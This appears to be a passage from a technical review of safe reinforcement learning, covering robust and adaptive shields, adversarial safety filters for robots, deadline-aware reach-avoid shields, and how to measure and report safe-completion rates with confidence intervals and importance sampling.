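If the designers don't know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them and allow for the error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a confidence interval for each probability and requires the budget condition to hold for the worst values in those intervals. The limit on the whole run then holds with the chosen confidence, which was 95% in the paper's experiments.

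The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit, and the shields that did exist were overcautious. Reward rose with the number of samples. Shields built from the estimates with no allowance for error often broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The measured safety rates came from only 15 test runs for each of three random seeds, so the theorem supports the guarantee much better than the tests do.

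The same condition covers an opponent who sees each action and picks from known replies, because each reply is another set of transition probabilities. But the experiments had no such opponent, and the paper leaves shields for stochastic games to future work.

This method needs a simulator to collect the samples before the agent starts learning. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect them while the agent learns. Their method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It counts the transitions that occur, and every 1,000 episodes it updates its intervals for these probabilities and recomputes the shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, assuming the worst values in the intervals.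 If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest.

A cautious shield can block a safe action merely because the agent has never tried it, so the agent never learns that it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action at 5% of steps. When they restricted these random actions to ones the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. But the shield can't guarantee safety during training if the agent sometimes ignores it.

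Each setting was run 100 times. In a collision-avoidance task where another aircraft changed altitude at random, the final policy failed with probability 8.3%, more than the 5% allowed for a single action. The shield mostly used its fallback in this task because the estimates were too uncertain for any action to pass.

The shield's lookahead length also matters. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that puts it at risk over 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well that can pull it in.

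| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: failure probability | Gravity: failure probability | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Brorholt and colleagues treat all other agents as noise, so a rival that changed its behaviour after training could make permitted actions dangerous.

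### Filters that simulate an opponent

A walking robot's state has too many dimensions to compute a risk for every action. A filter can instead simulate the robot taking its proposed action and then following a fallback policy against an opponent trained to be as damaging as possible. If the simulated robot stays safe, the real one takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, use a learned version of this idea. Their filter combines a fallback policy, a trained opponent and a critic that estimates how safe the robot will remain. They train these three parts first, using MAGICS (described earlier), then train the task policy with the filter in place.

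In Wu and colleagues' main test, two simulated four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each tried to reach the other's end first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They compared their method with eight others, using 3,900 trials for each pairing. Their method had the highest win rate, and its strongest opponent in the tests gained less against it than against any other method. They also tested a real robot against a human opponent whose tactics it had not met in training. A robot also wins if its opponent causes the collision, so a win doesn't always mean a safe arrival.

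A perfect filter blocks every action that could lead to failure and allows all others. Wu and colleagues proved that such a filter doesn't make a player's equilibrium policy exploitable, provided the other player also keeps to safe actions. A trained filter only approximates a perfect one.

As in tests against a trained opponent, a safe simulation doesn't prove that the action is safe, because the opponent may have missed a reply that would have caused a collision. An error in the simulator, such as overestimating the grip on a wet floor, can also make a dangerous action look safe. If the outcome is partly random, one simulated run isn't enough to distinguish a 1% risk from none.

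### When the safest action is to wait

A shield that prevents only collisions can stop the agent from ever arriving. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has backed into the bay, where it can stay at no risk. If the long way has a risk of 0.04 and the shortcut 0.10, the relative limit allows the vehicle only to stay. The absolute limit of 0.05 also allows the long way, but a driver who waits nearby could raise the long way's risk to 0.06. The vehicle would then stay in the bay forever, even if the driver never moved. Pandya and colleagues' simple safety filter, described earlier, had a similar problem.

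The remedy is to set a minimum for the reach-avoid probability itself. For each action, the shield computes the max-min probability of reaching the target safely afterwards, and it allows only actions that meet the minimum. This requires a deadline, because without one, staying in the bay for one more step doesn't lower the probability, so the shield always allows it and the vehicle can still stay there forever.

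Suppose the long way takes six steps and succeeds with probability 0.96, the shortcut takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.90, and the shield requires a success probability of at least 0.95. With seven steps left, the vehicle may stay where it is, because it can still take the long way on the next step. With six left, staying would leave time only for the shortcut, so the shield blocks both staying and the shortcut, and the vehicle must take the long way.

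Small losses can again accumulate over a run if the shield checks each action separately. A budget prevents this by limiting the total probability of colliding or arriving late, provided the shield includes the time left in the state and treats a missed deadline as another unsafe state. Against an opponent, the budget condition must hold for every reply the opponent can make. None of the experiments above tested such a shield.

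The remedy makes the computation harder because a horizon of 100 steps multiplies the number of states by about 100, and the model must include everything that affects whether the agent reaches the goal. In the Pacman experiment, for example, the shield's model could leave out the coins because they don't affect safety. If the goal were to collect them all, the model would have to track each one.

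It also makes lateness as bad as a collision. With two steps left, the shortcut is the vehicle's only chance of arriving in time, so a shield that falls back to the action with the highest reach-avoid probability will send it past the forklift at a 10% risk of collision. A shield that prevented only collisions would have kept it in the bay. The separate limit on collisions suggested earlier doesn't solve this, because no action at that point meets both limits. Designers have to decide in advance which limit to relax, and if the vehicle works among people, it should usually be the deadline.

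## How should a rate of safe completion be measured and reported?

Designers need trials to find out how often the vehicle arrives safely, whichever limit they relax. The usual measure is the safe completion rate, the share of test runs that reach the target without entering the unsafe set. A figure such as "91.3% success" on its own leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

That figure comes from Li and colleagues' three-cart test, in which the agent's network supplied the opponent and runs stopped after 1,000 steps. The paper gives no confidence interval and no number of training seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds usually produce different policies.) It also doesn't separate the 87 failures into collisions and runs unfinished at the cut-off. If all 87 were collisions, the observed collision rate was 8.7%. If none were, the true collision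 rate in this test is probably below 0.3%.

The success rate also depends on the starting states. Li and colleagues drew them from the set each network had learned, so a network that leaves out difficult states gets an easier test. With their largest penalty, the success rate rose but the set shrank. If the starts covered each set evenly, the part from which the agent succeeded shrank from 85.4% to 75.3% of the unpenalised set's size.

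### What 1,000 runs can show

Suppose each run succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of successes $X$ in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X=k) = \binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The 95% exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains the values of $p$ that are reasonably consistent with the observed number of successes, $k$. Its lower limit is the $p$ at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer would have that probability. For 913 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval runs from 89.4% to 93.0%. If a tester repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

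Statistical software can compute the limits directly. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the lower limit as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact method because the usual normal approximation is unreliable when the rate is near 0 or 1. For example, after 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs, this approximation gives a zero-width interval at 100%.

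With a failure rate of $f$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$, which equals 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$. So 2,995 runs without a failure are enough to support a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, and a rate of at least 99.99% requires about 30,000. If one run fails, 99.9% requires about 4,740 runs. These are one-sided limits. With no failures, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is about $3.7/n$.

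The formula also requires independent runs, so GS and colleagues draw a fresh starting state and fresh noise for each one. Suppose a tester runs a noise-free system with fixed policies 50 times from each of 20 starts. The 50 runs from each start are identical, so the tester has 20 results, not 1,000. If the agent succeeds from 18 starts, the correct interval is 68% to 99%, while treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give 88% to 92%.

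A yes-or-no outcome gives much tighter bounds than an average reward. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, a policy earned an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed lower bound on its true average was −273.54. The bound was this loose because the method they used for rewards accounts for the whole range of possible values, which was very wide.

### What the interval leaves out

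In the corridor game, a robot that always goes left succeeds 90% of the time against a guard who always goes right, but its probability of success against a worst-case guard is 20%. If it succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs against the guard who always goes right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 88.0% to 91.8%. More runs against that guard would narrow the interval around 90%, not move it towards the worst-case probability.

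The interval doesn't cover errors in the simulator either. GS and colleagues trained a simulated robot that failed in 2.87% of runs on a navigation task, and the interval's upper limit was 3.28%. Adding random errors to its actions made almost no difference. The robot failed in 68.15% of runs when they added sensor errors as well, with both kinds of error scaled to 10% of each variable's range. The 3.28% limit would not apply to a real robot with sensors that noisy.

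*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the quantity of interest as a policy's average performance over a stated distribution of real environments. Real trials can give a valid confidence interval for this average, but they are expensive. With 90 successes in 100 real trials, the exact interval still runs from 82% to 95%.

Another omission is the variation between training runs. Suppose five seeds produce policies with success rates of 95%, 92%, 90%, 85% and 60%, each measured over 1,000 test runs. The average is 84.4%. Pooling all 5,000 test runs gives an interval of about one percentage point either side, but this describes only these five policies. A standard interval for the training method, based on the differences between seeds, is about 17.5 points either side. It extends past 100%, a sign that five seeds are too few for a precise estimate.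 Designers deploying one policy need an accurate rate for that policy, but anyone planning to use the training method needs the results for all the seeds.

### Choosing the best seed or the worst opponent

Reporting only the best seed makes the reported rate too high, even when all the seeds are equally good. Suppose five seeds each produce a policy with a true success rate of 90%. If the designers test each policy 100 times and report the best result, they will report about 93% on average, because the best result is partly luck. They can still deploy that policy, but they should measure its rate again on fresh runs.

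Choosing the most damaging of several attackers has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of ten equally strong attackers. The tester should therefore discard the results used to choose the attacker and run it again.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) is a good model for this second stage. Its method selects the policy that needs the least communication between robots without performing much worse than a reference policy. For the final decision, each candidate and the reference are tested on the same fresh scenarios. Only scenarios in which one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. A candidate passes if its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference's, after allowing for chance and for the number of candidates.

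This allowance can change whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine noise settings and divided their 10% error allowance equally among them. On a driving task, one policy failed in 4.60% of runs without noise, below the permitted 5%. The corrected upper limit on its failure rate was 5.10%, so they rejected it. Without the correction, the limit would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

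### Stopping when the result looks good

An exact interval is valid if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. It is misleading if the tester checks the results along the way and stops at a favourable moment. A 95% interval misses the true rate about 5% of the time at any one check, but over ten equally spaced checks it misses at least once about 19% of the time.

In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found an error in most earlier work on estimating the best achievable probability of reaching a goal when the transition probabilities are unknown. Existing programs typically collected samples, computed an interval, and continued until it was narrow enough. With standard fixed-time intervals and unlimited samples, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at times.

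Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so the tester can stop at any time. Their program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method, partly because it used the data more efficiently.

The betting idea from the certificate monitor gives a sequential test. Suppose a tester wants to show that a vehicle fails in less than 1% of runs. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 after each clean run and by 0.2 after each failure, and stops if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Without failures, the test takes 373 runs, compared with 299 for a test of fixed length. Each failure adds about 200 runs, but the tester can continue after a failure without invalidating the result.

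### Failures too rare to wait for

Ordinary simulation takes too long to estimate the probability of very rare failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the failure probability. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs.

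Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Let $\omega_i$ be the random events in run $i$, $p(\omega_i)$ their normal probability and $q(\omega_i)$ their probability in the altered simulator. The estimated failure probability is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\;\frac{p(\omega_i)}{q(\omega_i)}.$$

Suppose a vehicle crashes only if its wheels slip at all three corners of a route, and it slips at each corner independently with probability 0.01. The true crash probability is then one in a million. If a tester raises the slip probability to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 0.000008, so the average over all runs is still expected to be one in a million. About 700 of these runs give the same accuracy as 100 million runs at the original slip probability.

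*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that the altered simulator must still produce every kind of failure. Suppose a sensor fault also causes a crash with probability 0.0001, but the tester's changes make that fault a hundred times rarer. The tester will almost certainly not see it in 700 runs, and will report a crash probability of about one in a million instead of about 101 in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the altered model fails more often.

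Testers rarely know in advance which events cause failures. The cross-entropy method starts with less severe events and shifts the simulator towards failures in stages, but its estimates can become unstable when there are several kinds of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of distributions to handle such cases. Its estimates were accurate for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 in its numerical examples. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies importance sampling to simulated car racing and to aircraft that must avoid hitting the ground.

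These methods can estimate the failure probability against one fixed opponent policy or a stated mix of fixed policies. They can't reweight an adversary's free choices, because those choices have no normal probability $p$.

### When a search gives no probability

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which searches for individual runs that fail, from estimating how likely failure is. If a falsifier finds 50 crashes in 1,000 attempts, the crash rate is not necessarily 5%, because the search was steered towards crashes. To correct for this, the tester needs to know how likely each run is in normal operation and how likely the search was to try it.

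Hsu and colleagues' search for defender moves proved that, for a third of the sampled starts, a defender could stop the attacker, but it doesn't measure how often a real defender would find the right moves. If the opponent's sequence of moves is fixed and the system is noisy, a tester can repeat the sequence on fresh runs and measure the probability of safe completion against that opponent. The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because the rule assumes random runs and an optimiser chose these.

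### How recent papers report their results

Four recent papers differ widely in what they report:

| Source | Opponent | Separate outcomes | Test runs and training seeds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS and colleagues | Noise and bounded disturbances | Task failure, safety failure, either | 10,000 runs per setting, one training seed | Exact limits with correction |
| Jiang and colleagues | None, stationary obstacle | No collision, goal reached | Ten seeds | None |
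| Pan and colleagues | None, noise in some tasks | Goal reached safely | Neither number given | None |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Noise, including a ghost that moves at random | Safety, reward | No number of seeds in the main text | None, but a proved limit on unsafe runs |

GS and colleagues report task failures and safety violations separately, which is very informative. One simulated walking robot failed its task in only 1.46% of runs but broke its safety limit in 99.78%. However, the limit allows some total safety cost per run, so a run can break the safety rules several times and still pass. Their joint rate is therefore not quite a reach-avoid probability. They measured each policy precisely, with 10,000 runs, but they used only one training seed and so learned almost nothing about how much results vary when training is repeated.

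Jiang and colleagues' goal-reaching rates of 100%, 90% and 70% are weak evidence that the methods differ if each of the ten seeds contributed one run. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists intervals for ten trials of 72% to 100% for ten successes and 40% to 89% for seven. It uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples than the simplest approximation. If two methods were equally good and three of their 20 runs failed, the chance that all three failures came from a particular one of them would be about one in ten.

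Pan and colleagues report reach rates to two decimal places, but it's unclear how much of that precision is real. What appears to be the same method reaches the goal in 88.67% of aircraft runs in one table and 87.64% in another. They also report average costs for "safe" and "unsafe" runs. On the navigation task, the averages (58.23 for safe runs, 74.07 for unsafe runs and 61.53 for all runs) imply that about 79% of runs were safe, which is almost the same as the reach rate. The "unsafe" group therefore seems to include any runs that avoided collision but didn't reach the goal.

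A paper can easily improve its reporting by separating the outcomes. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives separate rates for reaching the target, hitting an obstacle and a robot arm hitting itself. Its baseline, trained without obstacles, reached 86.6% of targets and hit an obstacle in 10.3% of runs, which leaves about 3% for everything else. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* reports timeouts, and separates crashes by the pursuer, by the evader and by both at once. This matters in a game, because an evader crashing on its own is not evidence that the pursuer is good.

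### A worked report

Suppose designers have trained a policy for a warehouse vehicle that must reach its dock within 200 steps. With invented numbers, their report could look like this:

| | Proved bound for the model | Most damaging opponent found | Stated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Every driver who stays below 1 m/s | Worst of ten attackers, each trained against the finished policy under the same speed limit | One of 40 recorded drivers, picked at random for each run |
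| Starting states | Every state in the loading area | Random states in the loading area | Random departures from the site's log |
| Evidence | Certificate and verifier | 2,000 fresh simulated runs | 3,000 simulated runs |
| Safe arrivals | At least 90.0% | 1,872 (93.6%) | 2,940 (98.0%) |
| Collisions | No separate bound | 98 (4.9%) | 24 (0.8%) |
| Unfinished at 200 steps | No separate bound | 30 (1.5%) | 36 (1.2%) |
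| 95% interval for safe arrival | Does not apply | 92.4% to 94.6% | 97.4% to 98.5% |

The notes below the table would include the fact that the designers trained five policies and picked this one using separate runs. The other four succeeded 93.1%, 92.2%, 88.7% and 71.5% of the time against the worst attackers trained against them. The notes would also list 60 real trials with cooperative drivers. All 60 succeeded, which supports a success rate of at least 95% in those conditions.

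The first two results give a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case probability of success. If the proof is correct, the vehicle succeeds with probability at least 90.0% from every start in the modelled loading area, against every permitted driver. Its worst-case probability from the least favourable start can't exceed its average success rate against a permitted attacker, so it is at most about 94.6%, allowing for chance in the test. The 98.0% describes ordinary use with these 40 drivers and doesn't narrow this range. Its interval doesn't account for the possibility that drivers at another site behave differently.

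If someone later finds a stronger attacker within the speed limit, the middle figure will fall, possibly as far as 90.0%, and the other two will stay the same.
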